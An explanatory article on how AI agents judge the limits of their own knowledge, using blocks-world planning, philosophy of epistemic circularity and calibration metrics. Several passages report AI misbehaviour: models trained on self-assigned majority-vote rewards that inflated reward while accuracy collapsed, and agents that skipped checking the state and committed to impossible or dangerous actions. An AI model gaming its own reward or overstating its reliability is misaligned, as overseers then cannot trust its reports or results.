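# How AI agents judge the limits of their own knowledge

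## Object level, meta-level and the blocks world

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing actions, such as moving a robot's arm, booking a flight or editing a file. It chooses them using what it knows about the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Self-assessment is an agent's judgement of whether its knowledge or ability is enough for a task. An agent that judges this well can ask for help, gather more information or decline the task, rather than carry out a faulty plan as if it were a good one.

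Psychologists call the human version of this ability metacognition, or cognition about cognition. AI researchers have borrowed the word. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the research on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) and found no agreed definition. Some researchers apply the term to any model that reflects on its output and revises it, while others reserve it for a model's ability to evaluate its own competence from its internal representations. An older and simpler vocabulary, from the psychology of memory, avoids most of this ambiguity.

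### Monitoring and control

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split cognition into two levels. The object level does the cognitive work, which in their case was storing and retrieving memories. The meta-level holds a model of the object level and uses it to direct that work. Monitoring carries information up to the meta-level and updates its model. Control carries information down to the object level and starts, continues or ends an action. Nelson and Narens compared control to speaking into a telephone handset and monitoring to listening. Control alone returns no information about the object level, so a system that regulates itself also needs monitoring.

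The relation between the two levels is asymmetric because only the meta-level has a model of the other. Two department heads who tell each other about their departments also exchange information, but neither is "meta" to the other. Another comparison is with a spy, who monitors without controlling.

A student preparing for an exam illustrates the loop. She decides how well she needs to know each item, studies one, and judges how well she has learned it. If she thinks she hasn't learned it well enough, she keeps studying it, perhaps with a different technique; otherwise she moves to the next item. This process depends on her judgement being right, and it often isn't. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, the experimenters told students to study each item until they were sure of getting it right on the test. The students then recalled 49 per cent of the items. Nelson and Narens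 therefore treated introspection as an imperfect instrument whose distortions could be studied, like those of a telescope. They still thought it essential to memory, since a system can use even distorted readings of itself to change what it does.

*Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) applies the two levels to AI. Perception, learning, reasoning and planning belong to the object level, and the meta-level monitors and assesses them. In one system the paper describes, a neural network fills in a Sudoku grid, a second network marks the cells that look wrong, and a conventional solver redoes those cells. The second network does the monitoring, and handing the marked cells to the solver is a simple form of control.

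Most of the progress that Shakarian reports is in detecting errors. He found very little work on broader forms of control, such as deciding how much effort to put into a problem or when to give up on it. Yet a warning's usefulness depends on how the system responds to it. In another system in his survey, slightly more than half of the error warnings were false alarms, but the system still reached an accuracy of 0.877 because a warning only triggered a second attempt by a stronger model.

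### What a planning agent knows

Automated planning is the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead to a goal. It suits the study of self-assessment because a researcher can write out everything the agent knows.

A *state* is the set of facts that hold at one moment. An *action* has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it adds to the state and the facts it deletes. The agent's rules for when an action is possible and what it changes make up its *action model*. Together these define a *transition function*, usually written γ, which maps a state *s* and an action *a* to the next state:

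γ(s, a) = (s − deleted facts of a) ∪ added facts of a, if s contains every precondition of a; otherwise γ(s, a) is undefined.

Applying an action means checking its preconditions, removing the facts it deletes, and then adding the new ones. A plan is a list of actions. It solves a task if each action can be applied when it is reached and the final state contains the goal.

The standard example is the blocks world, in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time to build given stacks. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, grant that it has little direct practical significance, but it is clear and simple, and it has been by far the most frequent example in the planning literature since the 1960s. Five kinds of fact describe any arrangement: on(x, y), ontable(x), clear(x), which means that nothing sits on x and the hand is not holding it, holding(x), and handempty. The file *4 Op-blocks world*,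 written in the planning language PDDL, defines four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up x | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | holding(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty |
| put down x | holding(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty | holding(x) |
| stack x on y | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) |
| unstack x from y | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty |

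Suppose that C sits on A, and B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Planning researchers know this task as Sussman's anomaly, and it defeats an agent that takes the two goals one at a time. If the agent puts A on B first, it must take A off again before it can move B. If it puts B on C first, it buries A under two blocks. A plan that works has six steps:

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
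|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | on(C, A), ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(C), clear(B), handempty |
| 1 | unstack C from A | ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(A), clear(B), holding(C) |
| 2 | put down C | ontable(A), ontable(B), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B), clear(C), handempty |
| 3 | pick up B | ontable(A), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(C), holding(B) |
| 4 | stack B on C | ontable(A), ontable(C), on(B, C), clear(A), clear(B), handempty |
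| 5 | pick up A | ontable(C), on(B, C), clear(B), holding(A) |
| 6 | stack A on B | ontable(C), on(B, C), on(A, B), clear(A), handempty |

The hand could not have picked up A first. The starting state does not contain clear(A), so γ is undefined for that action in that state.

### Three limits of knowledge

**A fact or rule is missing.** In this example, the starting state omits the fact clear(B), but the real blocks are unchanged. PDDL treats any fact that the description does not list as false, which *Planning with PDDL* (Ewing and Greenwald, 2026) calls the closed-world assumption. B therefore counts as covered, although no block is on it. The agent cannot pick B up or put anything on it, and no action can make clear(B) true, because the agent would need either a block on B to lift off or B already in its hand. A planner that searches every possibility will correctly find that no plan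 exists for this description, even though the six steps above would still work on the real blocks.

A missing rule causes the same kind of problem. Without "unstack", C can never be taken off A. More computing time helps in neither case, but looking at block B would supply the missing fact.

The same course notes happen to contain an example of a wrong rule. In the version of the four actions that Ewing and Greenwald print, picking up or unstacking a block does not delete the fact that the block is clear. A hand holding C therefore meets both preconditions for stacking C on C, because it holds the first block and the second is clear. If additions follow deletions, as is usual, the result is an empty hand and a clear block C resting on itself.

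In Sussman's anomaly, an agent with these rules could replace step 2, "put down C", with "stack C on C". No robot could stack a block on itself, but under these rules the new plan reaches the goal in six steps, the same number as the original, so a planner looking for the shortest plan has no reason to prefer the original. A program that checked the new plan against the same rules would accept it, and this circularity is central to the subject. Here the error can be found only if the agent acts and compares the result with what the rules predicted, or if someone supplies better rules.

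An agent with sound knowledge may still fail to find a plan, though this should be rare in the blocks world. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) shows that an agent can easily find some plan by putting every block on the table, then building the required stacks from the bottom up. With *m* blocks this takes at most 2*m* moves, where a move means lifting a block and setting it down. The paper also gives a quick test of whether a task has a solution, so an agent can know that a plan exists before finding one. Finding the *shortest* plan is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every case. The difficulty is that blocks can stand in one another's way, and it is hard to tell which ones to set aside first.

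General-purpose planners still fail to solve some blocks-world tasks. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave planners and language models the complete rules for 45 tasks with up to 477 blocks, and accepted valid plans of any length. The best of three leading planners solved 29 tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes per task, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34.

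Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, increased the number of blocks that the goal mentions. Beyond about 25 blocks, the planner LAMA, which accepts longer plans in exchange for speed, failed or returned increasingly wasteful plans. Gemini 3 Pro handled more than 100, though it also failed intermittently on large tasks.

The general planners failed here because they lacked a good strategy for this kind of task, not because they lacked facts about blocks. Slaney and Thiebaux's *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world* reports that programs specialised for the blocks world can handle ten thousand blocks in a second, with plans close to the shortest. In the reasoning that Corrêa and colleagues inspected, Gemini often used a suitable strategy, unstacking everything and then building. A strategy could also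 count as knowledge, which blurs the line between this limit and a missing rule, but the distinction is useful because the remedies differ. An agent that lacks a good strategy needs more time, a better method or another solver, and more facts about the blocks would not help it.

A symbolic planner such as LAMA plans using only an explicit list of facts and rules, which a person can read and correct line by line. A language model also draws on what it learned in training, even when the prompt states the rules. That knowledge is stored in billions of numerical weights, where nobody can locate the rule for "unstack".

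Corrêa and colleagues measured this dependence by replacing every name in their tasks with a random string, which makes no difference to a symbolic planner. Of 360 tasks of eight kinds, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205 with the ordinary names and 152 with the random ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and 231. The effect was uneven, and in the blocks world alone, Gemini 3 Pro solved slightly more tasks with the random names. There is also no guarantee that a language model's plans are valid, or that it will find a plan where one exists. When it returns a bad plan, it may not be possible to tell from the plan alone whether the model lacked a rule, had one wrong or made a mistake in the search.

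### Four views of self-assessment

Researchers disagree about how an agent should judge its own limits. Some think it should keep an explicit model of its own reasoning and consult that model to explain and repair its failures. Others think it can judge its reliability from internal signals that arise as it works on a problem. A third group considers the agent's past performance the best evidence, together with tests of the assumptions behind its present plan. A fourth holds that only a check by something other than the process that produced the plan can certify that the plan will work.

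## Why predicting an action's effects is not judging one's own knowledge

An agent might judge a plan by running it through its action model, or by handing it to the kind of plan verifier the fourth view favours. Neither check can expose an error in the rules it relies on, as the plan to stack a block on itself showed. A small change to the blocks world illustrates how much predicting from the rules can differ from judging the rules themselves.

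### Flat and rounded tops

Suppose some blocks have rounded tops. The agent's rule for "stack x on y" adds on(x, y) whatever the shape of y, so the agent always predicts that a stacked block will stay put. The rule can't include shape because none of the five kinds of fact in the blocks world describes it. But the agent also has a camera and keeps a log outside its action model. After each of its past 60 stacks, it used the camera to record the shape of the lower block and whether the upper one was still in place.

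| Top of the lower block | Stacks tried | Stacks that held | Rate | Action model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 40 | 39 | 0.975 | always holds |
| Rounded | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | always holds |
| All | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | always holds |

Now the agent considers a plan with three stacks, two onto flat tops and one onto a rounded top. Applying γ step by step gives a final state that contains the goal, so the action model predicts success. The log gives a different figure:

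0.975 × 0.975 × 0.30 ≈ 0.29

Multiplying the rates assumes that the stacks are independent, so that whether one holds has no bearing on the others. If a falling block tended to knock over its neighbours, or the hand's grip weakened during the day, the product would be wrong.

The transition function gives the state that follows an action if the rules are right. The log records how often the rules have been right in similar cases. An agent cannot calculate this from the transition function, however much computing it does, because the rules contain no record of where they have failed. An agent can also make predictions about its own reasoning, such as how long a search will take. The first view builds on such predictions, but they can be as wrong as predictions about blocks.

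The agent should put the 0.30 into its action model as the probability that stacking on a rounded top succeeds, because the new model would predict better. But the agent can be wrong about a probability in its model, as it can about any other part, so it would still need to judge whether 0.30 is right. Twenty trials fit a true rate between roughly 0.15 and 0.5, a margin that the statistical guarantees of the third view try to take into account. The figure also may not carry over to heavier blocks or a sloping table.

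### The choice of comparison class

If the agent had not noted the shapes, it would have only the pooled rate of 0.75. That rate is right for a block drawn at random from the same mixture, but it is too low for every flat top and too high for every rounded one. Using the pooled rate, the agent would give any plan with three stacks a 0.42 chance of success, when the chance is about 0.93 if all three are flat and about 0.03 if all three are rounded.

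Classes can be too fine. If the agent sorted its log by shape, colour, weight and time of day until each class held a single stack, every rate would be 0 or 1. The same difficulty arises in theories of knowledge. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) described a person who sees a tree and believes that a tree is there. One can classify this as forming a belief about a tree from how things look, about a nearby tree from sense experience, or about one's surroundings from sense experience, and these descriptions may differ in reliability. Alston left the problem aside because his argument did not depend on it, but an agent that has to produce a number cannot. It needs some reason to think that shape matters and colour doesn't, and this reason will come partly from what it already believes about blocks.

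### A gauge checked against itself

The log is informative because its entries came from the camera, not the stacking rule. If the agent had saved time by filling in the log from γ, it would have applied its rule after each stack, concluded that the block had stayed put, and entered a success, so the log would show 60 successes out of 60.

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel made this kind of procedure famous with the story of Roxanne, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge indicates without knowing whether it is reliable. When it reads "full", she believes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full, and she concludes that the gauge was right that time. She does the same on other days with other readings. In the version in Barnett's *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013), she has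 a flawless record for the gauge after ten days and infers that it is reliable, without ever having looked in the tank.

Vogel called this bootstrapping and used it as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge, eyesight and inductive reasoning are all reliable, so reliabilism seems to imply that she comes to know that the gauge is reliable, though she has done nothing to find out. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* identifies the missing step as an independent check, such as comparing the gauge with a dipstick.

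Bayes' theorem gives another way to see what is wrong. Roxanne would have obtained a perfect record whether the gauge was accurate or stuck:

P(perfect record | reliable) = P(perfect record | unreliable) = 1

The record therefore doesn't change the probability that the gauge is reliable. The camera log can change it, because its results could have supported the gauge or counted against it. If stacks on rounded tops held 95 per cent of the time, the chance of six or fewer successes in 20 would be far below one in a billion.

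Alston was more forgiving of such arguments. He called an argument epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source with premises that come from that source. His main example was the argument that perception is reliable because, in a long list of perceptual beliefs, 97 per cent were true. Checking one of those beliefs, such as that there was a goldfinch outside the window, requires somebody to look, whether out of the window or at a photograph. The argument is not circular in the ordinary logical sense, because its conclusion is not among its premises, but anyone who accepts the premises is already relying on the conclusion in practice. Alston called a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability is epistemically circular, and thought it plausible that perception, memory and reasoning are all basic.

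Alston argued that the circularity does not by itself prevent the argument from justifying its conclusion. On many theories, a perceptual belief is justified if it rests on experience in the normal way and there is no reason to doubt it. The believer need not first show that perception is reliable. Requiring this would start a regress, since the belief in reliability would need a further justified belief behind it. However, an epistemically circular argument cannot persuade someone who truly doubts the source. In later work, quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he conceded that this offers "a stone instead of bread". A crystal-ball gazer could also maintain that, if the ball is reliable, its record will show that it is, so the argument does not help to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, which was the purpose of asking.

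For the block-stacking agent, that concession matters more than the defence. Someone deciding whether to let a robot build a tower needs a report that would differ depending on whether the robot's rule is good or bad, but the log filled in from γ would be the same either way. Alston's excuse for perception also doesn't apply to the agent's stacking rule, which is not a basic source because the camera can check it.

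Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne goes wrong. Some hold that she may trust the gauge about fuel but not about itself. Barnett defends a qualified version of the view that she had no right to trust an unverified gauge about anything, so her mistake comes on the first day. Barnett's view seems to better explain the error of the agent that fills in its own log. The agent adds up the entries correctly, but the source of each entry needs correcting.

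### Models that grade themselves

Developers of language models have encountered a problem similar to bootstrapping. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a model trained by majority vote, in which the model's most frequent answer to each problem was treated as correct and the model was rewarded for giving it. Performance rose at first. Then the self-assigned reward jumped while accuracy on separate tests collapsed, because the model had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 training steps while the reward kept rising. In another run, accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent.

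The parallel with Roxanne is incomplete because a model's separate attempts at a problem can disagree, unlike a single gauge. Agreement among them therefore carries some information at the start of training. *Checking the Checkers* reports one case in which only 37 per cent of the majority answers were correct, but 92 per cent of the rewards were. This is possible because when the majority is wrong, most other wrong answers differ from it and so correctly earn no reward. But as training rewards agreement, the variety that made agreement informative disappears.

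Outside information can prevent this. In the same review, adding a program that checks formal proofs of the majority answer gave nearly the same average score as training on the true answers (35.40 against 35.56). *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) treats when a model's votes can replace verification as an open question, and asks whether the errors that make vote-based rewards differ from verified ones have a shared component. This matters because scattered errors can cancel out over many problems, while shared ones push training in the same wrong direction.

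### The Independence principle

A person can be in the agent's position too. Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, argued that when we learn that somebody disagrees with us, we should assess their belief without relying on our own original reasoning about the disputed matter. This principle, known as Independence, is meant to rule out the reply "I am right, so she is wrong, so her disagreement gives me no reason for doubt", which anyone could use against any number of experts.

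In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen extended the idea to all evidence about one's own reliability. In his main example, Alicia draws a logical conclusion about some people's birthdays and is 99 per cent confident of it. She then learns that someone has given her a drug. People who take it feel clear-headed, but 30 per cent of the conclusions they confidently reach in such problems are wrong. Christensen thinks it would be irrational for Alicia to recheck that her premises entail her conclusion and infer that the drug has not affected her, even if her logic was perfect. She should treat herself as a measuring device and ask how often a conclusion is true when a person in her condition is confident of it. That would lower her confidence to about 70 per cent.

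This fits the block-stacking agent closely. Its reading is "the block will stay", its condition is that the lower block has a rounded top, and the reading was correct in 6 of 20 past cases like this. The agent may use the block's shape in this calculation, even though the shape is also evidence about the tower. Christensen allows for this with the example of a friend who is bad at splitting restaurant bills that contain the digit 7. The figures on the bill support an answer, and they also indicate who probably got it wrong. Under Independence, an agent may not rely on the soundness of the reasoning in question, but it may use facts about that reasoning.

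Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, points out that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" can refer to one episode of reasoning or to reasoning of that type. Which meaning we use determines whether an agent can count a second run of its planner as an independent check. A second run may well expose a memory fault that spoiled the first, but if the rule is wrong, every run will repeat the error. To deal with a faulty rule, the agent needs Christensen's version, which requires independence from the evidence's direct support for the conclusion, however often one goes through it.

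### Objections to Independence

Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, argues that the original principle is false. Suppose you live at 10 Maple Street and know that Adams, a former tenant, has moved out. A postal worker who keeps seeing letters for Adams believes that Adams still lives there. Lord thinks you may dismiss her opinion by citing what you know about who lives in your home, which is the same reasoning that supports your own belief. He grants that you could dismiss her on other grounds, such as having more evidence than she does, but he finds it bizarre that you could cite having more evidence and not the evidence itself. He also rejects a version of the principle restricted to people with the same evidence, since a philosophy professor may correct a student by pointing to the sentence that the student misread.

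Lord's objection would matter if a second robot predicted that the tower would stand and had only a delivery list describing all the blocks as flat. The agent has seen the rounded top and should be free to say so. The objection is much weaker when the agent is judging its own rule, because nobody in that case is less well informed than the agent, and citing the rule to defend the rule still gives no support for it.

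Christensen discusses a more awkward counterexample from Andrew Moon. Boris hears from a reliable source that Peggy is at a party, and that if she is there, Quinn is unreliable about her whereabouts. Quinn then tells him that Peggy isn't there. Boris dismisses this, and seems right to, but he relies on the very belief that Quinn disputes. An agent could face the same situation if its camera showed block A on block B, positioned where A would cover a side sensor, and the sensor then reported that nothing was on B. Christensen replies that Boris need not assume that Peggy is at the party. Boris can reason instead that a source with a good record has contradicted one with no known record and explained why it might be wrong, and that in such cases the source with the good record is usually right. The agent could reason the same way if it had records of how its camera and sensor each perform.

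Christensen leaves two difficulties partly open. The first is that an agent may have no record at all, for instance when it first meets a pyramid. He suggests that people have some default entitlement to trust their own thinking, since without it they could hardly believe anything. This is much less convincing for a stacking rule that someone recently gave an agent. The agent's designer can choose a starting probability that the rule is right, but would need to justify that choice.

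The other difficulty is that doubt can spread. Christensen imagines Isaac, who loathes his country's president and believes the man is a habitual liar. Isaac knows that his loathing may distort this belief, and he has reason to fear that it also distorts his estimate of how far he can be trusted on the subject. He should presumably lower his confidence further, but Christensen has no settled account of how much further, or of when to stop correcting.

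### What the log depends on

The block-stacking agent has a mild form of Isaac's problem. Its log is independent of the stacking rule, but it depends on the camera that saw the blocks and the memory that stored the results. Suppose the camera missed half of the 14 collapses on rounded tops, and the log recorded them as successes. The log would then show 13 successes out of 20, and the agent would estimate the three-stack plan's chance of success at about 0.62 instead of 0.29. That is a serious error, but it is still closer to the truth than the action model's prediction that the plan is certain to succeed.

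An agent could check its camera with a pressure sensor, and check the pressure sensor with something else. If the agent had to establish that every source was reliable before using it, the agent could never begin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this to an ancient sceptical puzzle called the problem of the criterion, in which one needs to know which sources are reliable to know which beliefs are true, and vice versa.

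A check can be useful to the agent even if it sometimes fails, as long as it is unlikely to fail in the same cases as the thing it checks. Whether a check is independent therefore depends on the particular doubt it is meant to address. A camera with random faults will sometimes misjudge a tower, but it has no special tendency to see rounded stacks as standing. A camera that looked straight down might have that tendency, if it could not tell a block resting on a dome from one that had slid off and come to rest beside it. The agent would then misjudge the shapes its rule gets wrong and also miss the collapses that would have revealed the problem, however much more it logged with the same camera.

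An independent source is also useless if the agent does not consult it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four language models on planning problems that required 2 to 30 actions. When the agents could choose to inspect the state, they did not, and they committed to actions that were impossible or potentially dangerous. They also rarely recognised impossible tasks, although their instructions included a warning that some tasks might be impossible.

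### Marking the doubtful parts of a rule

The log treats the action model as a sealed box and counts how often it was right. Planning researchers have developed another method, which opens the box and marks the rules that may be wrong. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, let the person who writes an action model add *possible* preconditions and effects to the certain ones. With K such doubts there are 2^K ways to settle them, each of which gives a completed model. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the completed models in which it reaches the goal:

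R(π) = sum of P(Dᵢ) over every completed model Dᵢ in which π succeeds

Suppose the designer of the block-stacking agent thinks there is a 0.9 probability that stacking x on y requires y to have a flat top, and a 0.2 probability that it requires x to be light. Each precondition may or may not be necessary, so there are four completed models. She treats the two uncertainties as independent, and assumes that if a necessary precondition isn't met, the stacking fails and the block stays in the hand.

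| What stacking really requires | Probability | Light block on rounded top | Heavy block on flat top | Heavy block on rounded top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Flat top only | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | fails | succeeds | fails |
| Light block only | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Both | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | fails | fails | fails |
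| **Models in which it succeeds** | | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| **Robustness** | | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

The original action model predicts success for all three actions. The count of models separates the last action from the other two, and the probabilities show that putting a heavy block on a flat top is by far the safest. Putting a light block on a flat top would succeed in all four models.

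*Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* (Weber and Bryce, 2011) presents a planner called DeFault, which looks for plans that fail in few completed models, and an agent called Goalie that uses it. Some of the test problems had up to 10,000 doubts, which makes it impossible to list every completed model, so DeFault can count causes of failure instead. *Planning, Acting, and Learning in Incomplete Domains* (Weber, 2012) gives an example of a three-action plan with five doubts, and therefore 32 completed models. The plan fails if the first action needs a fact that is absent, if the first action destroys a fact that the second needs, or if the second action destroys a fact and the third turns out to need it. At least one of these causes is present in 26 of the 32 models. DeFault compares plans by the number of such minimal causes, giving priority to those that involve a single doubt, because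 a single doubt usually makes the plan fail in more models than a combination does.

Goalie resolves doubts as it carries out the plan. If it tries to put a heavy block on a rounded top and the block stays in its hand, at least one of the two suspected preconditions must be real, which rules out the first row of the table. If it then succeeds in putting a light block on a rounded top, a flat top is unnecessary, and only the third row remains. A version of Goalie can also question a human expert. It did best when it asked about doubts that affected its current plan, starting with those whose answers were hardest to predict.

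In Weber's tests, the version of DeFault that counted only single-doubt causes found a better plan than an optimistic planner, which ignored the doubts, on 629 problems and a worse one on 155. But it solved only 1,075 problems within the time limit, while the optimistic planner solved 1,751. When Goalie acted on the plans, DeFault's plans tended to fail and need replanning less often, but on harder problems the whole process could take up to ten times as long.

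### Chance, ignorance and doubts nobody listed

A completed model treats an unknown precondition as a fixed fact. Nguyen and colleagues stress that this differs from chance, using the example of a robot whose gripper may be unable to lift heavy balls. Its attempts to lift them will either all fail or all succeed, depending on whether it has this fault, so trying again doesn't help.

The probabilities for rounded blocks depend on whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from an unknown fact. If each stack holds by chance with a probability of 0.30, three stacks will all hold with a probability of 0.027, but an agent allowed three attempts at one stack will succeed with a probability of about 0.66. If a single unknown fact decides whether rounded tops work at all, and has a probability of 0.30 of being favourable, both figures are 0.30. The log contains 6 successes and 14 failures on rounded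 tops, which supports chance or some further difference among the blocks. A single success shows that a flat top is not a strict precondition, while a single failure with nothing else missing shows that it is. So if nothing else was missing, none of the four completed models fits the log.

A deeper limit is that the method assumes the true model is on the list. A robustness of 1 means only that a plan succeeds in every listed model. If the designer had considered weight but not shape, there would be two completed models, and putting a light block on a rounded top would succeed in both. Its robustness would be 1, although its chance of success is 0.30 according to the log.

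She could try to be safe by listing every possible precondition. With three blocks, the blocks world has 16 possible facts: six of the form on(x, y), three each for ontable, clear and holding, and handempty. Any subset of these might be an action's true preconditions, which makes 65,536 candidates for each action. None of them mentions shape, because the vocabulary has no word for it. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) addresses this harder case, where features are missing from the model altogether. Its algorithm uses example plans from human teachers, searches for simple candidate models that would account for them, and picks the plan most likely to succeed across those models. It raised success rates in tests where the experimenters had deleted features from a complete model. The agent still depends on a list, but the list now comes from what the teachers happened to do.

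An agent can use the camera log to detect an error that nobody listed. Even an agent with no notion of shape would see that 15 of its 60 stacks had collapsed when its rule predicted that none would. The pooled success rate of 0.75 is a poor guide to any particular block, but the agent would be able to infer from it that its rules were missing something before anyone could say what.

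## How self-assessment is measured

To measure how well an agent judges itself, a researcher records the agent's stated probability of success, *p*, and the outcome, *y*, for each attempt, where *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The log has to cover many tasks, because one rating isn't enough to tell why someone misjudges their own ability. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives the example of people who rate their own memory once, on a scale from 1 to 10. Someone whose rating is too high may dislike giving herself low marks, or she may be unable to tell when her memory is failing.

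### Four scores

The simplest score is overconfidence:

overconfidence = mean of *p* − mean of *y*

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this average. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids some of the cancelling by comparing confidence with success among tasks that received similar ratings. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, divide the scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, or bins, and weight each bin by its share of the tasks:

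ECE = sum over bins of (share of tasks in bin) × |success rate in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the average squared error, so lower is better:

Brier score = mean of (*p* − *y*)²

AUROC uses only the order of the ratings. It takes every possible pair of one success and one failure, and counts how often the success had the higher confidence:

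AUROC = (pairs in which the success is higher + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Consider three agents that each succeed on 4 of 10 tasks.

| Stated probability of success | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on successes, 0.7 on failures | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.298 | 1.0 |
| Always 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

The agent with two levels of confidence has the worst calibration error. Its confidence is 0.1 too low on its four successes and 0.7 too high on its six failures, so its error is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.46. But anyone who noticed the pattern could use its ratings to pick out every failure. The agent that always states 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, and its ratings would help someone estimate how many of the next ten tasks will succeed, but not which ones.

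The choice of bins affects the result. With two bins, 0.7 and 0.9 would fall into the same bin, and the two-level agent's calibration error would drop to 0.38. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that binning underestimates the true error, so a low ECE can be partly due to wide bins. But narrow bins contain fewer tasks, so their success rates are less reliable. The block-stacking agent faced the same trade-off when it chose how finely to sort its log.

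### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose an agent believes that a plan will work with probability *q*, but states *p*. The Brier score it should expect is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on the number the agent states, and the squared term is zero only when *p* = *q*, so the agent does best by stating what it believes. If *q* is 0.4, stating 0.4 gives an expected score of 0.24, while stating 0.8 gives 0.40.

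Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Some reasonable-looking scores lack it. If a developer penalised the absolute difference between *p* and *y* instead of the squared difference, an agent with *q* = 0.4 would expect a penalty of 0.48 for stating 0.4 and only 0.40 for stating 0, so it would do better by pretending to be certain of failure. ECE isn't proper either. An agent can bring it to zero by stating its overall success rate every time, even if it knows much more about the individual tasks.

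The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination. Fleming and Lau give a standard way to separate them:

Brier score = outcome variance + squared calibration error − resolution

Outcome variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for all three agents. Resolution measures how much the success rate differs between levels of confidence, so it is zero for the two agents that never vary their rating. The two-level agent has a resolution of 0.24 but a squared calibration error of 0.298. Its poor calibration worsens its score more than its good discrimination improves it, so it scores worse than the agent that always states 0.4.

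### What rescaling can repair

A developer with access to the log could replace the two-level agent's 0.9 with 1 and its 0.7 with 0, which would reduce its calibration error and Brier score to zero. She could also replace the other agent's constant 0.8 with 0.4. This would remove its calibration error but leave its AUROC at 0.5, because any formula applied to a constant 0.8 gives the same number for successes and failures. More generally, any rescaling that keeps the ratings in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged.

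A common method is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to past outcomes and converts a raw score *z* into a probability:

new probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*az* + *b*))

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but much less well calibrated. They corrected this well on most of their datasets with a version of Platt scaling that fits a single number. The method relies on new tasks resembling the ones used for fitting. A rescaled agent's calibration is therefore based on its past performance and may not hold when the tasks change.

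In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex estimate whether code changes written by the same model were correct. The ECE was 0.42. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced it to 0.30, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.01. But the AUROC was only 0.58, or 0.55 with the instruction to look for bugs, and Platt scaling could not raise it, so the rescaled reviewer is not much more useful than the agent that always states 0.4.

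### Risk and coverage

A risk-coverage curve shows the effect of letting an agent decline tasks. Suppose the agent attempts only the tasks on which its confidence reaches some threshold. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) defines *coverage* as the share of tasks the agent accepts and *selective risk* as the failure rate among those. The curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold is lowered.

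| Coverage | Selective risk, two-level agent | Selective risk, either constant agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

These figures assume that the agent chooses at random among tasks with equal confidence. A common summary is the area under the curve. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes it by averaging the risk on the task the agent is most confident about, the risk on its top two, and so on up to all ten. The result is 0.26 for the two-level agent and 0.60 for the others. No agent that fails on six of ten tasks could score below 0.26, so *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports the excess over this ideal value.

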